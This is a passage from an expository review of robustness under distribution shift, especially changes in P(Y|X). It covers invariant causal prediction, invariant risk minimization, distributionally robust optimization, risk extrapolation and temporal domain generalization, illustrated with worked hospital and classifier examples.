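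*LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation to Tabular Y|X-Shifts* uses many more pairs, with 7,650 shifts between places in three data sets on income, mobility and public health insurance. It attributes the prevalence of changes in P(Y|X) in tabular data to missing variables and hidden confounders. A missing variable also explains the age example, where P(Y|X) changed only for the developer who had not recorded age. But the number of pairs overstates the amount of independent evidence. It is three times the number of ordered pairs among 51 places, presumably the American states and Washington, D.C., so one unusual state affects 100 of the pairs in each data set.

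Gardner, Popović and Schmidt (2023), in *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift*, seem to find the opposite. They tested 19 methods on 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks from health care, finance, education, public policy and voting. For example, a model might be trained to predict hospital readmission for patients from some admission sources and tested on patients from another. Tuned decision-tree models lost between 1.3 and 34.5 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the task. The loss correlated with the change in P(Y), at about 0.7, but not clearly with their measure of change in P(Y|X). They suggest, as an exploratory finding, that covariate shift may explain more of the remaining loss than changes in P(Y|X) do.

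Their measure can't support that suggestion. They trained a neural network on the training population, fed it inputs from both populations and compared the activations in one of its layers. This comparison doesn't use the deployment labels, so reversing every one of them wouldn't change the measure. It is another measure of how the inputs changed, and its correlation with their measure of covariate shift is 0.99. But that correlation depends on two intensive-care tasks, which have values in the tens of billions on both measures. No other task exceeds 14 million on either. Gardner and colleagues do warn that their measures are only approximations and can't show what caused a loss of accuracy.

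The relationship with P(Y) is real, but it doesn't identify the type of shift either, because all three types can change P(Y). Gardner and colleagues acknowledge that they use "label shift" for any such change. In some tasks the relationship is also partly arithmetic. One task is to predict whether a child has a high blood lead level, where poverty levels differ between training and deployment. All 12 methods were right 97.1% of the time in training and 92.0% in deployment, almost certainly because they predicted "not high" for every child. If so, the loss of 5.1 points is the increase in the share of children with high levels, and it would have been the same under covariate, label or concept shift.

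We also can't tell from the tasks how common any kind of shift is, because Gardner and colleagues chose them for their difficulty. They included only data sets on which good models became significantly more or less accurate after the shift. If there were several plausible ways to split a data set into training and deployment populations, they picked the one with the largest loss of accuracy. This selection makes sense for a benchmark, but it excludes cases in which P(Y|X) changed and accuracy did not.

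They also found that methods that were more accurate in training tended to be more accurate in deployment, with a correlation of 0.81 across all tasks and methods. This doesn't conflict with Liu and colleagues' warning that such patterns can break down when P(Y|X) changes. Some tasks are easier than others in both populations, which produces a correlation across tasks even if training accuracy doesn't help in choosing a method for a particular task.

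## Robustness when P(Y|X) changes: what must be fixed or bounded instead

Suppose a classifier with two possible labels is wrong for a share e of cases. If every true label then flips, so that each patient who counted as ill now counts as healthy and vice versa, the classifier's error becomes 1 − e. A model that was wrong 10% of the time is now wrong 90% of the time. Accuracy changes by |1 − 2e|, so with a tolerance of 5 percentage points, only classifiers with an error between 47.5% and 52.5% are robust to the flip, and these perform about as well as a coin toss.

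For any fixed rule, one can construct a deployment distribution in which the inputs are as common as before but every label differs from the rule's prediction, so the rule is always wrong. Michel (2021), in *Learning Neural Models for Natural Language Processing*, uses such flipped labels to argue that defining distribution shift as any difference between training and deployment is too broad to be useful. Li, Mao and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Properties of Robust Learning under Distributional Shifts*, likewise note that reliable learning is generally impossible if the shift is arbitrary and nothing is known about it. In narrower experiments, González and colleagues also found that none of the six methods they tested for estimating class frequencies was robust to all the kinds of shift they simulated.

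This is consistent with Freiesleben and Grote's claim that robustness doesn't require a fixed P(Y|X). Their claim requires only that a useful model stay accurate over some domain in which P(Y|X) changes, while the flipped labels show that no useful model stays accurate over the domain of all possible changes. P(Y|X) doesn't have to stay fixed, but the domain has to exclude most of the ways it could change. Label shift excludes them by fixing P(X|Y). One can also fix the relationship between the target and part of the input, limit how far the distribution may move, or assume that it moves at random.

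### One stable relationship and one that reverses

Suppose a model predicts whether a patient has a disease from a genetic marker and from whether the patient's file has a red sticker. The marker raises the risk of the disease. In every hospital, 75% of people with the marker are ill, compared with 25% of people without it. In hospitals A and B, staff mostly put stickers on the files of ill patients. In hospital C, where the developer wants to use the model, staff mostly put them on the files of healthy patients.

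| | Hospital A (training) | Hospital B (training) | Hospital C (deployment) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patients with the marker | 50% | 30% | 50% |
| Ill patients with a sticker | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Healthy patients with a sticker | 10% | 20% | 90% |
| P(ill \| marker) | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| P(ill \| marker and sticker) | 96% | 92% | 25% |
| Accuracy of "ill if sticker" | 90% | 80% | 10% |
| Accuracy of "ill if marker" | 75% | 75% | 75% |

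P(Y|X) changes completely for the full input, and so does P(X|Y), so this is a concept shift. Yet the rule "ill if marker" is perfectly robust to it. P(Y|Φ(X)) stays fixed, where Φ(X) is the part of the input that the rule uses, here the marker.

Wong, Gleason and colleagues (2024), in *Weighted Risk Invariance*, describe such situations with the factorisation

$$P_e(\Phi, S, Y) = P_e(\Phi)\;P(Y \mid \Phi)\;P_e(S \mid Y)$$

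The index e stands for the environment, here the hospital. Φ is short for Φ(X), the invariant features, and S is the "spurious" features, whose relationship to the target differs between environments. Only the middle factor is the same in every environment. In Wong and colleagues' example, the share of smokers may differ between hospitals while smokers' risk of lung cancer does not. Assuming this is more plausible than assuming that P(Y|X) stays the same when X includes everything a hospital records.

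Assuming that P(Y|Φ(X)) stays fixed amounts to assuming covariate shift for a smaller set of inputs. So again, whether prediction in hospital C counts as extrapolation depends on which inputs the developer records.

Using "ill if marker" instead of "ill if sticker" lowers accuracy in hospital A by 15 percentage points. Ignoring the sticker helps only if its relationship with the diagnosis changes a lot in another hospital. If stickers in hospital C agreed with the diagnosis 76% of the time, "ill if sticker" would still be the better rule.

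### Finding the stable inputs

In 2016, Jonas Peters and co-authors proposed invariant causal prediction, a method for finding stable inputs. It assumes that, given all of its direct causes, the target Y has the same distribution no matter how anyone intervenes on the other variables (Nastl and Hardt, 2024, *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*). The method searches for sets of inputs with this property by testing, for every subset of the inputs, whether the distribution of Y given that subset is the same in all training environments. It returns the inputs that belong to every subset that passes.

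In the example there are four subsets:

- No inputs: 50% of patients are ill in hospital A and 40% in hospital B, so this fails.
- The sticker alone: 90% of patients with a sticker are ill in A and 73% in B, so this fails too.
- The marker and the sticker: the probability of illness with both is 96% in A and 92% in B, which is another failure, given enough patients to detect the difference.
- The marker alone: 75% and 25% in both hospitals, so it passes.

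The method returns the marker, but it is conservative. If half the patients had the marker in both hospitals, prevalence would be 50% in both, so the empty subset would also pass. The method would then return nothing, because the empty subset contains no inputs.

Testing all subsets becomes impossible with many inputs, and a single pixel of an image is unlikely to be a cause of anything. Arjovsky and co-authors therefore introduced invariant risk minimization in 2019, which learns a representation Φ instead of selecting inputs. The idea is that a single predictor w on top of the representation should be optimal in every training environment:

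$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\;\sum_e R_e(w\circ\Phi)\quad\text{such that}\quad w\in\arg\min_{\bar w} R_e(\bar w\circ\Phi)\ \text{ for every } e$$

R_e is the expected loss in environment e. If Φ keeps only the marker, the best predictor outputs 75% or 25% in both hospitals, so the constraint holds. If Φ keeps only the sticker, the best output for a patient with a sticker is 90% in A and 73% in B, so no single w is optimal in both.

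If R_e counted only wrong diagnoses, "ill if sticker" would be optimal in both training hospitals and would satisfy the constraint. The loss must also penalise wrong probabilities, because only the probabilities show that the sticker predicts illness differently in each hospital.

### Where the search for invariance fails

Both methods can rule out only relationships that vary between the training environments. Suppose hospital B used stickers exactly as hospital A does. P(ill | marker and sticker) would be the same in both, and invariant risk minimization would keep the sticker because it lowers the loss. In hospital C, the model would be right 10% of the time. Invariant causal prediction would still return only the marker. The marker alone also passes the test, and the method keeps only the variables that appear in every passing subset.

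Two environments are often not enough, even if they differ. When there are many spurious features, a model can combine them so that their changes cancel out in the training environments but not elsewhere. Wong and colleagues prove that their method discards the spurious features in a linear regression, but the theorem requires more environments than spurious features. With hundreds of spurious features, that could mean collecting data from hundreds of hospitals, which few developers have.

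A different problem arises when the invariant features become more or less common. Suppose only 5% of people without the marker are ill, rather than 25%. "Ill if marker" is then right for 75% of people with the marker and 95% of people without it, so its accuracy is 85% in hospital A and 89% in hospital B. A method that looks for equal losses in all environments, such as risk extrapolation, will penalize the right rule for this difference. Wong and colleagues show that such methods can fail to find the invariant predictor even with unlimited data. In their setting, invariant risk minimization does find it with unlimited data, but needs more data when the invariant features shift.

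Their remedy is to weight the cases so that the invariant features have the same distribution in each pair of environments before comparing the losses. In the example, the developer would give more weight to people with the marker in hospital B. This is difficult because the weights depend on the invariant features, which the developer is trying to find. Wong and colleagues therefore alternate between estimating the weights and fitting the model, and report better results than widely used alternatives on simulated data and image benchmarks.

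Benchmark results for this kind of method have mostly been disappointing. Nastl and Hardt describe a large 2020 comparison on images in which no method designed for new domains, including invariant risk minimization, systematically outperformed ordinary training. *A Causal Inspired Early-Branching Structure for Domain Generalization* (2024) reports that most methods, including invariant risk minimization, only matched ordinary training on WILDS, a benchmark of shifts that occur in practice. The paper's own method, which also draws on causal reasoning, outperformed ordinary training on almost all of the data sets.

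### Do causal features transfer better?

Nastl and Hardt tested the underlying idea more directly. They took 16 prediction tasks with tabular data from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and sorted the features by hand, using published research and the advice of a medical practitioner. "Causal" features almost certainly influence the target and are hardly influenced by it. "Arguably causal" features may also be effects of the target, or only plausibly influence it. In the diabetes task, they classed sex, marital status, education and former smoking as causal, obesity and diet as arguably causal, and high blood pressure and heart disease as anti-causal, meaning that diabetes causes them.

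They then trained many kinds of model on each set of features, with 50 rounds of tuning per method, and tested them on a population not used in training. For diabetes, the populations differed by race. In all 16 tasks, models with all features were more accurate than models with only causal features, both in the training population and in the new one. Accuracy also fell at least as much for the models with only causal features as for the models with all features. Adding anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new population.

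Invariant risk minimization and similar causal methods need at least two training populations, which eight of the tasks provided. On those tasks, they performed about as well as standard models that used only the causal or arguably causal features. Methods that search for causes automatically, such as invariant causal prediction, either failed to run or selected features that were no better than the hand-picked ones.

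This is strong evidence against the rule of thumb "use only causes". However, the causal sets were often tiny, with 4 of 23 features for income and 5 of 7,491 for the length of a stay in intensive care, so these models left out most of the available information. On some tasks the models also performed similarly, such as diabetes, where about one percentage point separated them in the new population. Nastl and Hardt don't claim to refute the theory that the causal predictor has the lowest worst-case error if all direct causes are among the inputs and the other variables may change by any amount. They think that real tabular data rarely meet these assumptions, and that the burden of proof is now on those who recommend causal methods.

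Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, replied that the supposedly causal features were not stable. In the three tasks with the largest gaps (income, public health insurance and voting), many of the features that Nastl and Hardt had classed as causal or arguably causal were among those whose relationship to the target had changed most. Place of birth and race in the income data are examples. For many of the other features, that relationship had hardly changed. They conclude that the features were either misclassified or confounded by something not recorded in the data.

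They also constructed a case in which the causal feature wins. The data follow

$$y = a\,x + s\,\mathbf b^{\top}\mathbf r + \varepsilon$$

where x is the causal feature, **r** contains the non-causal ones and ε is normal noise with variance 1. In training, s = 1. When s was still 1 in the test data, a linear regression on all features was better. When s was −1, a regression on x alone was better.

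If all features are independent with mean 0 and variance 1, a model with all features has a squared error of 1 + (1 − s)²‖**b**‖², and a model with only x has a squared error of 1 + s²‖**b**‖². With ‖**b**‖² = 1, reversing the relationship (from s = 1 to s = −1) raises the first error from 1 to 5 and leaves the second at 2. The two errors are equal at s = 1/2, so the relationship between **r** and y has to lose more than half its strength before the model that ignores **r** has the lower error. This helps to explain why no such case appeared in 16 tasks.

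Machlanski and colleagues call **r** non-causal, but their equation computes y from it. The result depends on which coefficient stays the same, not on what causes what. They make a similar point about symptoms, which are effects of an illness but can still be stable predictors across all the populations in a study.

Their reply successfully defends the theory, but it doesn't make the advice usable. If experts with access to the medical literature can't tell which features are stable, a developer without labelled data from the new population can't either.

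*Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (Sreekumar and Boddeti, 2025) studies a case where the causal structure is known. A hidden yes-or-no variable, A, determines another, B, and both affect a point's position in a plane. A network has to infer A and B from that position. In 400 of the 40,000 training cases, the researchers intervened by setting B with a coin toss, which made it independent of A.

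After ordinary training, the network predicted A with 99.97% accuracy without the intervention and 58.56% with it. A and B still agree in half of the cases after the intervention. If the network remained almost perfect on those, it was right for only about 17% of the others. The boundary for B is simpler than the one for A, so the network had apparently learned to recognise B and use it as its prediction for A. Giving the 400 cases as much weight as all the others raised accuracy with the intervention to 68.65% but lowered accuracy without it to 93.24%.

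The position of a point determines A exactly, with or without the intervention, so P(Y|X) never changed in this experiment. The network failed because it relied on B, whose relationship to A did change. Sreekumar and Boddeti require the network's internal representations of A and B to be independent on the interventional cases. They report that this reduced the loss of accuracy on the synthetic data, face images and toxic text detection. Their method needs some interventional data and knowledge of what the intervention changed, neither of which was available for the 16 tabular tasks.

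### Limiting the size of the change

If no relationship stays exactly fixed, it may be enough that none changes very much. With a loss of 1 for a wrong prediction and 0 for a right one, this is easy to prove. Let E be the set of all pairs (x, y) for which the model f is wrong, meaning f(x) ≠ y. The error is the probability of this set, so

$$|R_q(f)-R_p(f)| = |q(E)-p(E)| \;\le\; \sup_A |q(A)-p(A)| \;=\; \tfrac12\sum_{x,y}|q(x,y)-p(x,y)|$$

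The inequality holds because E is one of the sets A in the supremum. The right-hand side is the total variation distance between the two joint distributions. If this distance is at most 0.05, every classifier is robust with a tolerance of 5 points, whatever the kind of shift.

In the symptom example, the label shift that raises the share of ill patients from 10% to 50% has a distance of 0.40. The accuracy of "always healthy" falls by exactly 40 points, so the bound can't be improved in general, but the accuracy of "ill if symptom" doesn't change.

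The new variant from the previous section changes both P(Y|X) and P(X|Y), but the distance between the old and new distributions is only 0.04. No classifier can lose more than 4 points of accuracy, because the variant affects only 4% of patients. A classifier can therefore be robust to a concept shift even when no relationship stays fixed, if the change is small.

With two classes and an unchanged P(X), the distance has a simple meaning:

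$$\mathrm{TV}(p,q)=\sum_x p(x)\,\big|q(\text{ill}\mid x)-p(\text{ill}\mid x)\big|$$

This is the average change in a patient's probability of illness. The change may be large for a few patients as long as the average is small.

Bounds of this kind are often useless in practice. Michel notes that those based on total variation or the Kullback–Leibler divergence are generally vacuous. If a single normally distributed input shifts by 0.3 standard deviations, the total variation distance is 0.12. If 100 independent inputs all shift by that much, the distance is 0.87, and the bound allows accuracy to fall by 87 percentage points. If a new scanner makes every image slightly brighter and none of its images could have come from the old scanner, the distance is 1, even if the model ignores brightness.

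Michel describes an alternative distance that counts only differences that matter to the kind of model in use. The developer trains a classifier to tell training inputs from deployment inputs. If the classifier's lowest achievable error is ε, the distance is 2(1 − 2ε), which is 0 when the classifier does no better than chance and 2 when it makes no errors. In later comparisons, this measure was competitive at predicting how much accuracy language models lose in a new domain. But it uses only the inputs, so it would be 0 if every label flipped but the inputs stayed the same.

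### Training for the worst case

The total variation bound applies to a model that already exists. Distributionally robust optimization uses a similar idea to choose one. The developer specifies a set 𝒬 of distributions that might occur, called the uncertainty set, and looks for the model whose worst expected loss over that set is lowest:

$$\min_{f}\;\max_{q\in\mathcal Q}\;\mathbb E_{(X,Y)\sim q}\,[\,\ell(Y,f(X))\,]$$

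If the deployment distribution is in 𝒬, the model's loss on it can't exceed this worst case. The set 𝒬 has the same role as the domain in Freiesleben and Grote's definition, but the method minimises the worst loss rather than the change in loss.

Michel lists two conditions for this to be useful. The set must contain the distributions that will occur, and it must not be so pessimistic that no model does well on all of it. In the sticker example, suppose 𝒬 contains only the two training hospitals. "Ill if sticker" is right at least 80% of the time in both and "ill if marker" only 75%, so the method chooses the sticker and fails in hospital C. If 𝒬 also contains hospital C, the method chooses the marker. No rule can then guarantee more than 75%, because the sticker doesn't help predict the disease when averaged over hospitals A and C.

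Developers who don't have a list of environments often define 𝒬 as every distribution within a certain distance of the training distribution. If the distance is total variation, an adversary can move a share ρ of the probability from cases the model gets right to cases it gets wrong, so a model with training error e has a worst-case error of e + ρ (up to a maximum of 1). Because ρ is the same for every model, minimizing worst-case error selects the model with the lowest training error, just as ordinary training does.

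For ρ = 0.4, the worst-case error is 50% for "always healthy" and 60% for "ill if symptom", so the method picks "always healthy". The label shift from 10% to 50% ill also has a distance of 0.4, but "ill if symptom" is wrong only 20% of the time there. The 60% comes from distributions in which the symptom is only weakly related to the disease. If the developer restricts 𝒬 to label shifts in this range, the method picks "ill if symptom", so choosing the right kind of shift can matter more than making 𝒬 larger. Michel criticizes sets defined by a distance because they contain distributions that are unrealistic or exceedingly hard to learn, and because they often can't enforce even a simple restriction like covariate shift. He instead trains a second model to generate difficult distributions, so 𝒬 contains only distributions that model can represent. In his experiments with language data, this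 produced more robust classifiers than earlier versions of the method.

Li and colleagues calculate what the size of the set costs. They use the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far one has to move the data to turn one distribution into the other, and they call the radius of the set r. If d is the distance between training and deployment, their bound on the excess loss in deployment has the form

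$$L\cdot\max(0,\,d-r)\;+\;C(r)\;+\;\text{a remainder that does not depend on } r$$

L limits how steeply the loss can change with the data. The first term is L times the part of the shift that the set doesn't cover. With L = 2 and d = 3, it is 6 for ordinary training (r = 0), 4 for r = 1 and 0 for r = 3. The second term is what caution adds to the bound. It keeps growing with r, so beyond r = 3 a larger set only makes the bound worse.

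Choosing a good radius therefore requires some idea of how large the shift will be. Li and colleagues compare distributionally robust optimization with robust satisficing, in which the developer sets an acceptable loss τ instead of a radius. The method then finds the decision for which the expected loss exceeds τ by the smallest possible multiple of the distance from the training distribution. They find distributionally robust optimization preferable if one knows the size of the shift but not its direction. Robust satisficing can be better if one knows the direction, for example that demand for a product will rise, but badly underestimates the size. These findings mostly come from comparing upper bounds, which may not rank the methods in the same order as their actual losses, but simulations of inventory decisions showed a similar pattern.

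### Many small random changes

Assuming that a relationship stays fixed and assuming the worst case are both rather extreme. If two research teams follow the same protocol in different cities, their data will differ in many small ways, but nobody chose those differences to cause harm. Jeong and Rothenhäusler (2025) model this kind of change in *Out-of-distribution generalization under random, dense distributional shifts*. They divide all possible cases into m groups of equal probability, multiply each group's probability by an independent random factor, and rescale the results to add up to 1. As a result, P(X), P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) all change a little.

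For large m, the average of any quantity φ in the changed population is then approximately normally distributed around its original average, with standard deviation

$$\delta\,\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(\varphi)}$$

The number δ measures the strength of the shift and is the same for every φ. For the average target among cases in some group A of inputs, the standard deviation is

$$\delta\,\sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{Var}(Y\mid X\in A)}{P(X\in A)}}$$

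so P(Y|X) is least stable for rare inputs and for those that leave the most doubt about the target.

In the symptom example with δ = 0.1, P(ill | symptom), originally 31%, has a standard deviation of about 9 points, and P(ill | no symptom), originally 2.7%, has a standard deviation of about 2 points. The standard deviation of the accuracy is 3 points for "always healthy" and 4 points for "ill if symptom". With a tolerance of 5 points, "always healthy" passes with a probability of about 90% and "ill if symptom" with a probability of about 79%. The random changes are as large as the sampling error in a study of 100 patients, but collecting data on more patients from the same place doesn't reduce them.

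This no longer fits Freiesleben and Grote's definition, which requires the target to stay within the tolerance for every change in the domain. A normal distribution has no upper limit, so whatever the tolerance, some possible changes exceed it. The model instead gives a probability that the target stays within the tolerance, which is closer to what Freiesleben and Grote call uncertainty quantification.

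Jeong and Rothenhäusler developed the model after noticing a pattern in data on gene activity in 44 human tissues. They computed covariances for 1,000 random pairs of genes in each tissue. For some pairs of tissues, the covariances in one predicted those in the other well (R² of 0.71 in one case), but for others there was almost no relationship (R² of 0.02). Their model explains this by letting the random factors of different populations be correlated.

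It also suggests combining data with one weight for each data set, rather than an importance weight for each person. Jeong and Rothenhäusler tested this by predicting incomes in Texas and Washington State from Californian data, then adding data from Puerto Rico. Their method kept the error consistently low after the Puerto Rican data was added, and did better than both equal weights and importance weights.

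The assumption is that the changes have no particular direction. This is plausible for replications of a study but much less plausible for the stickers in hospital C, where a single deliberate practice reverses one relationship and leaves the others unchanged.

### Adversarial examples

In the usual adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters an image too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier that had recognised a harmless mole now labels it as skin cancer. The correct label hasn't changed. If inputs determine their labels and the attack never takes an input across the true boundary, P(Y|X) is fixed and only P(X) changes. The new inputs are often ones that the training distribution would hardly ever produce. This is why Carvalho and colleagues can treat adversarial attacks as a form of covariate shift. By Freiesleben and Grote's criterion, resisting them would then count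 as extrapolation, although it is among the best-known robustness problems.

That changes if the classes overlap. Suppose a blood reading averages 0 in healthy people and 2 in ill people, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group and equal numbers of both. An attacker who knows the diagnoses lowers every ill person's reading by 0.5 and raises every healthy person's by 0.5. Nobody's true diagnosis changes, but the probability of illness at a reading of 2 falls from 88% to 73%, because the two groups' readings now overlap more. The best threshold is still 1, but its accuracy falls from 84% to 69%. So P(Y|X) can change in the population even when each person's label stays the same.

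Here the defender assumes a limit, η, on how far the attacker can move a reading, rather than a fixed P(Y|X). A model is then safe for a person if it gives the same answer for every reading within η of their true one. Without a limit, the attacker could give every ill person the reading of a healthy one.

In invariance-based adversarial examples, the attacker instead changes the input so that the correct label changes but the model's prediction doesn't. For example, removing the top stroke of a handwritten 7 might make people read it as a 1 while the classifier still outputs 7. The rule that assigns labels to images hasn't changed in this case either, and the model is wrong because its output doesn't respond to a change that affects the correct label.

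Protecting a model against the usual attack can make this problem worse. Suppose an image of a 7 and an image of a 1 are 0.6 units apart. A model that labels the 7 correctly and gives the same answer for everything within 1 unit of it will mislabel the 1. Requiring the same answer within some distance of an input is safe only if everything within that distance has the same true label, so the developer has to know where the true labels change before choosing the distance.

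For images, developers usually assume that a small enough margin is safe. Text has no obvious equivalent, since a single word such as "not" can reverse the meaning of a sentence. Michel therefore proposes evaluating attacks on translation systems by how much they change the meaning of the original sentence. If an attack changes the meaning, a different translation may be correct.

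## Extrapolating a relationship that itself changes

Freiesleben and Grote's argument starts from the premise that extrapolation holds P(Y|X) fixed. Some researchers use the word for methods that assume the opposite.

### Risk extrapolation

*Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (Krueger, Caballero and colleagues, 2021) assumes that the deployment distribution will differ from training in the same ways as the training environments differ from one another, but possibly by more. It defines extrapolation as going outside the convex hull of the training environments, rather than of single inputs. For example, if the training environments are two hospitals, any mixture of their patients lies inside the hull, and going outside it requires giving one hospital a negative weight.

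With m training environments and expected errors R_e(f), they minimise the worst weighted error:

$$\max_{\substack{\sum_e\lambda_e=1\\ \lambda_e\ge\lambda_{\min}}}\;\sum_{e=1}^m \lambda_e R_e(f) \;=\; (1-m\lambda_{\min})\max_e R_e(f)+\lambda_{\min}\sum_{e=1}^m R_e(f)$$

If the minimum weight λ_min is 0, this is the error in the worst environment. If λ_min is −1 and a model has errors of 0.1 and 0.3 in two environments, the weights are −1 and 2, and the worst case is 2 × 0.3 − 0.1 = 0.5. The two errors differ by 0.2, and the calculation adds another 0.2 to the larger one.

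In the earlier sticker example, the rule "ill if sticker" is wrong for 10% of patients in hospital A and 20% in hospital B, while "ill if marker" is wrong for 25% in both. Minimising the worst error in these two training hospitals therefore selected the sticker rule. With a minimum weight of −1, the sticker rule's worst case becomes 2 × 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.3 and the marker rule's stays at 0.25, so the method selects the marker rule, which is better in hospital C.

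The 0.3 is the sticker rule's error in an imaginary hospital whose distribution is twice hospital B's minus hospital A's. As in the real hospitals, 75% of patients with the marker are ill. But 56% of patients with both the marker and a sticker are ill, compared with 96% in A and 92% in B. The method has therefore extrapolated to a different P(Y|X). Krueger and colleagues say that they don't assume a fixed P(Y|X).

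These imaginary hospitals become impossible when the minimum weight is below about −1.14, because some combinations of marker, sticker and illness then get a negative probability. To reach the sticker rule's actual error of 90% in hospital C, the minimum weight would have to be −7, and −110% of patients would have the marker. Krueger and colleagues acknowledge the problem of negative probabilities but do not settle how it affects the optimisation. It does no harm in this example, because any minimum weight below −0.5 selects the marker.

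In practice Krueger and colleagues prefer a variant called V-REx, which minimises the sum of the errors in the training environments plus a multiple of their variance. At their most extreme settings, both versions require these errors to be equal. Krueger and colleagues prove that in a linear model with squared error this requirement is enough to find the causal coefficients, provided that the inputs include all direct causes of Y, the noise is equally large in every environment and the environments include three different interventions on every input. If a coefficient is wrong, the errors can be equal only if every value at which the interventions set that input solves the same quadratic equation. The equation has at most two solutions, so a third value makes the errors unequal.

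Krueger and colleagues acknowledge that when some environments are harder to predict than others, their method can't distinguish that difference from a failure to learn, and may make predictions equally bad everywhere. It did poorly on their simulated data with such environments, where invariant risk minimization succeeded.

Krueger and colleagues also tested V-REx on Colored MNIST, a set of red and green handwritten digits where colour predicts the label well in training but the association reverses in the test. In the 2020 version of the paper, V-REx was right 68.7% of the time on the test, invariant risk minimization 66.9% and ordinary training 17.1%. The best possible score without using colour is 75%. They mark some of these results as tuned on the test environment.

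V-REx's advantage over ordinary training disappeared on DomainBed, a suite of benchmarks, with settings chosen using only the training environments. V-REx scored 52.1% on the suite's version of Colored MNIST, and ordinary training scored 52.0%. On three collections of photographs and drawings, V-REx was 0.5 points better, 0.1 points better and 0.8 points worse.

Later papers have added little new evidence on V-REx. *Robust Domain Generalization under Divergent Marginal and Conditional Distributions* (2026) lists it as 0.6 points worse than ordinary training on one image collection and 0.8 points better on another, but takes these figures from earlier publications. *A Language Anchor-Guided Method for Robust Noisy Domain Generalization* (2025) also reuses older results. At a noise level of 25%, V-REx scored below ordinary training in all five comparisons, though by only 0.1 points in two of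 them. *Reliability-Aware Checkpoint Selection for Domain Generalization* (2026) included V-REx among five methods in 540 new runs, but it aimed to find out which saved version of a model to use, and its main results are averages over all runs.

The small differences may have a theoretical explanation. *An Online Learning Approach to Interpolation and Extrapolation in Domain Generalization* (2021) proves that, under one definition based on reweighting the training environments, extrapolation takes exponentially more computation than interpolation, but ordinary training is statistically optimal in the worst case for both. Since ordinary training often fails in practice, the paper suggests that other definitions of extrapolation may be better.

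### Predicting the next decision rule

Temporal domain generalization tries to predict how a rule will change, whereas risk extrapolation produces a single rule that should withstand change. *Parameter-Efficient Temporal Domain Generalization* (Cai, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as learning from an ordered series of past data sets how a model should evolve, and extending that evolution to future dates without any future data. According to *FreKoo++* (2026), some methods predict only the next period, while others can produce a model for any future time.

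Suppose two measurements place each patient on a circle, with patients spread evenly around it. A line through the centre separates the ill from the healthy, and it rotates by 10 degrees a year. P(X) and P(Y) stay the same, with half the patients ill each year, but P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) change every year, so this is concept shift.

A developer has labelled data from years 0 to 9, during which the line turned from 0 to 90 degrees. A model whose line is off by δ degrees is wrong for δ/180 of patients.

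| Model | Error in year 10 (true angle 100°) | Error in year 14 (true angle 140°) |
|---|---|---|
| One line for all past years (45°) | 30.6% | 52.8% |
| Latest line (90°) | 5.6% | 27.8% |
| Coefficients extrapolated from the last two years | 0.2% | 6.2% |
| Angle extrapolated from the last two years | 0% | 0% |

In the third row, the developer describes each line by two coefficients, the cosine and sine of its angle, and adds their latest yearly change once for every year ahead. This works well for one year, but the predicted angle falls behind later because the true coefficients move around a circle while the prediction moves along a straight line. The predicted angle never passes 175 degrees, however far ahead the developer predicts.

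Coefficients can also mislead because different values can describe the same line. Tripling both coefficients for year 8 changes none of that year's decisions. But if the developer then extrapolates from years 8 and 9, the predicted angle for year 10 is about 241 degrees, and the model is wrong for 79% of patients.

Madaan, Chopra and Cho (2025), in *Temporal Generalization*, describe the same difficulty in neural networks, where very different parameters can compute the same function. They reduced it by starting each period's training from the previous period's model. They then tested extrapolation of the form

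$$\tilde\theta = \theta_t + \alpha\,(\theta_t-\theta_{t-1})$$

where θ_t contains the parameters for period t and α is the size of the step. They compared it with averages of past models and with a version of the latest model whose parameters they had shrunk towards zero. The tasks included language modelling, news summaries, satellite images and yearbook portraits.

None of these methods consistently beat using the latest model. Shrinking the parameters helped with language modelling and summaries but not with other tasks. For news summaries, Madaan and colleagues chose α with the help of future data, which a real developer wouldn't have. The best α was often below one or even negative, so it was sometimes better to move the parameters backwards. They conclude that progress depends less on new algorithms than on reasonable assumptions about how the data change. They did not test more complex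 methods that train a second network to predict parameters, which they considered impractical for large models.

Cai and colleagues reduce that cost by keeping a pretrained network fixed and adding an update

$$\Delta W(t) = B\,F_t\,A, \qquad F_t=\exp(tW)$$

to its weights. B and A are the same at all dates, and only the small matrix F_t changes, in a way that the learned matrix W determines. A matrix that rotates a plane by 10t degrees has exactly the form exp(tW), so this assumption suits steady rotation.

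Their main controlled test used two interlocking crescents of points that rotate by 18 degrees per step. They trained on 15 steps and tested on the next five. With a small language model as the pretrained network, their method had an error of 0.6%, compared with 11.8% for the best earlier method and 12.7% for a model trained only on the last step. One earlier method placed the boundary correctly one step ahead, but the boundary stopped rotating after that.

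The gains were smaller on real data. Cai and colleagues trained models to classify yearbook portraits by gender, using pictures from 1930 to 1969, and tested them on pictures from 1970 to 2013. The error was 13.8% with ordinary training and 9.3% with their method. For news headlines, the error fell only from 29.2% to 28.4% with a small network and from 19.3% to 19.0% with a much larger one. Ordinary incremental fine-tuning did slightly better than their method when the larger network was used to predict the subject of a scientific paper from its title.

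These are the developers' own tests, and they don't contradict Madaan and colleagues, who used only stored models, not the older data. Cai and colleagues' largest gain came on the steadily rotating crescents, where their assumption about the change was correct. *Scaling Up Temporal Domain Generalization via Temporal Experts Averaging* (2025) instead forecasts how much weight to give models from different periods in an average. In Cai and colleagues' tests with the smallest networks, it did worse than ordinary training on both the crescents and the portraits. In the circle example, an average with no negative weights could not produce a line at 100 degrees from lines between 0 and 90.

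### Adding time to the inputs

Freiesleben and Grote have a good reply to the rotating line, which is that P(Y|X) changes only because the developer left out the year. If the year is an input, a single rule determines who is ill in every year, with the line's angle equal to 10 times the year. The relationship is then fixed and the year is outside its training range, so this is ordinary out-of-support extrapolation, like predicting y at x = 2 from inputs between 0 and 1.

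In *Projection and Projectability*, Corfield makes the same point about induction in general. Philosophers say we "project" a regularity when we expect it to hold for unobserved cases. Corfield observes that projecting a regularity to new times or places involves covariate shift if time or place counts as an input. People usually leave these inputs out without thinking about it, because they assume time and place are irrelevant.

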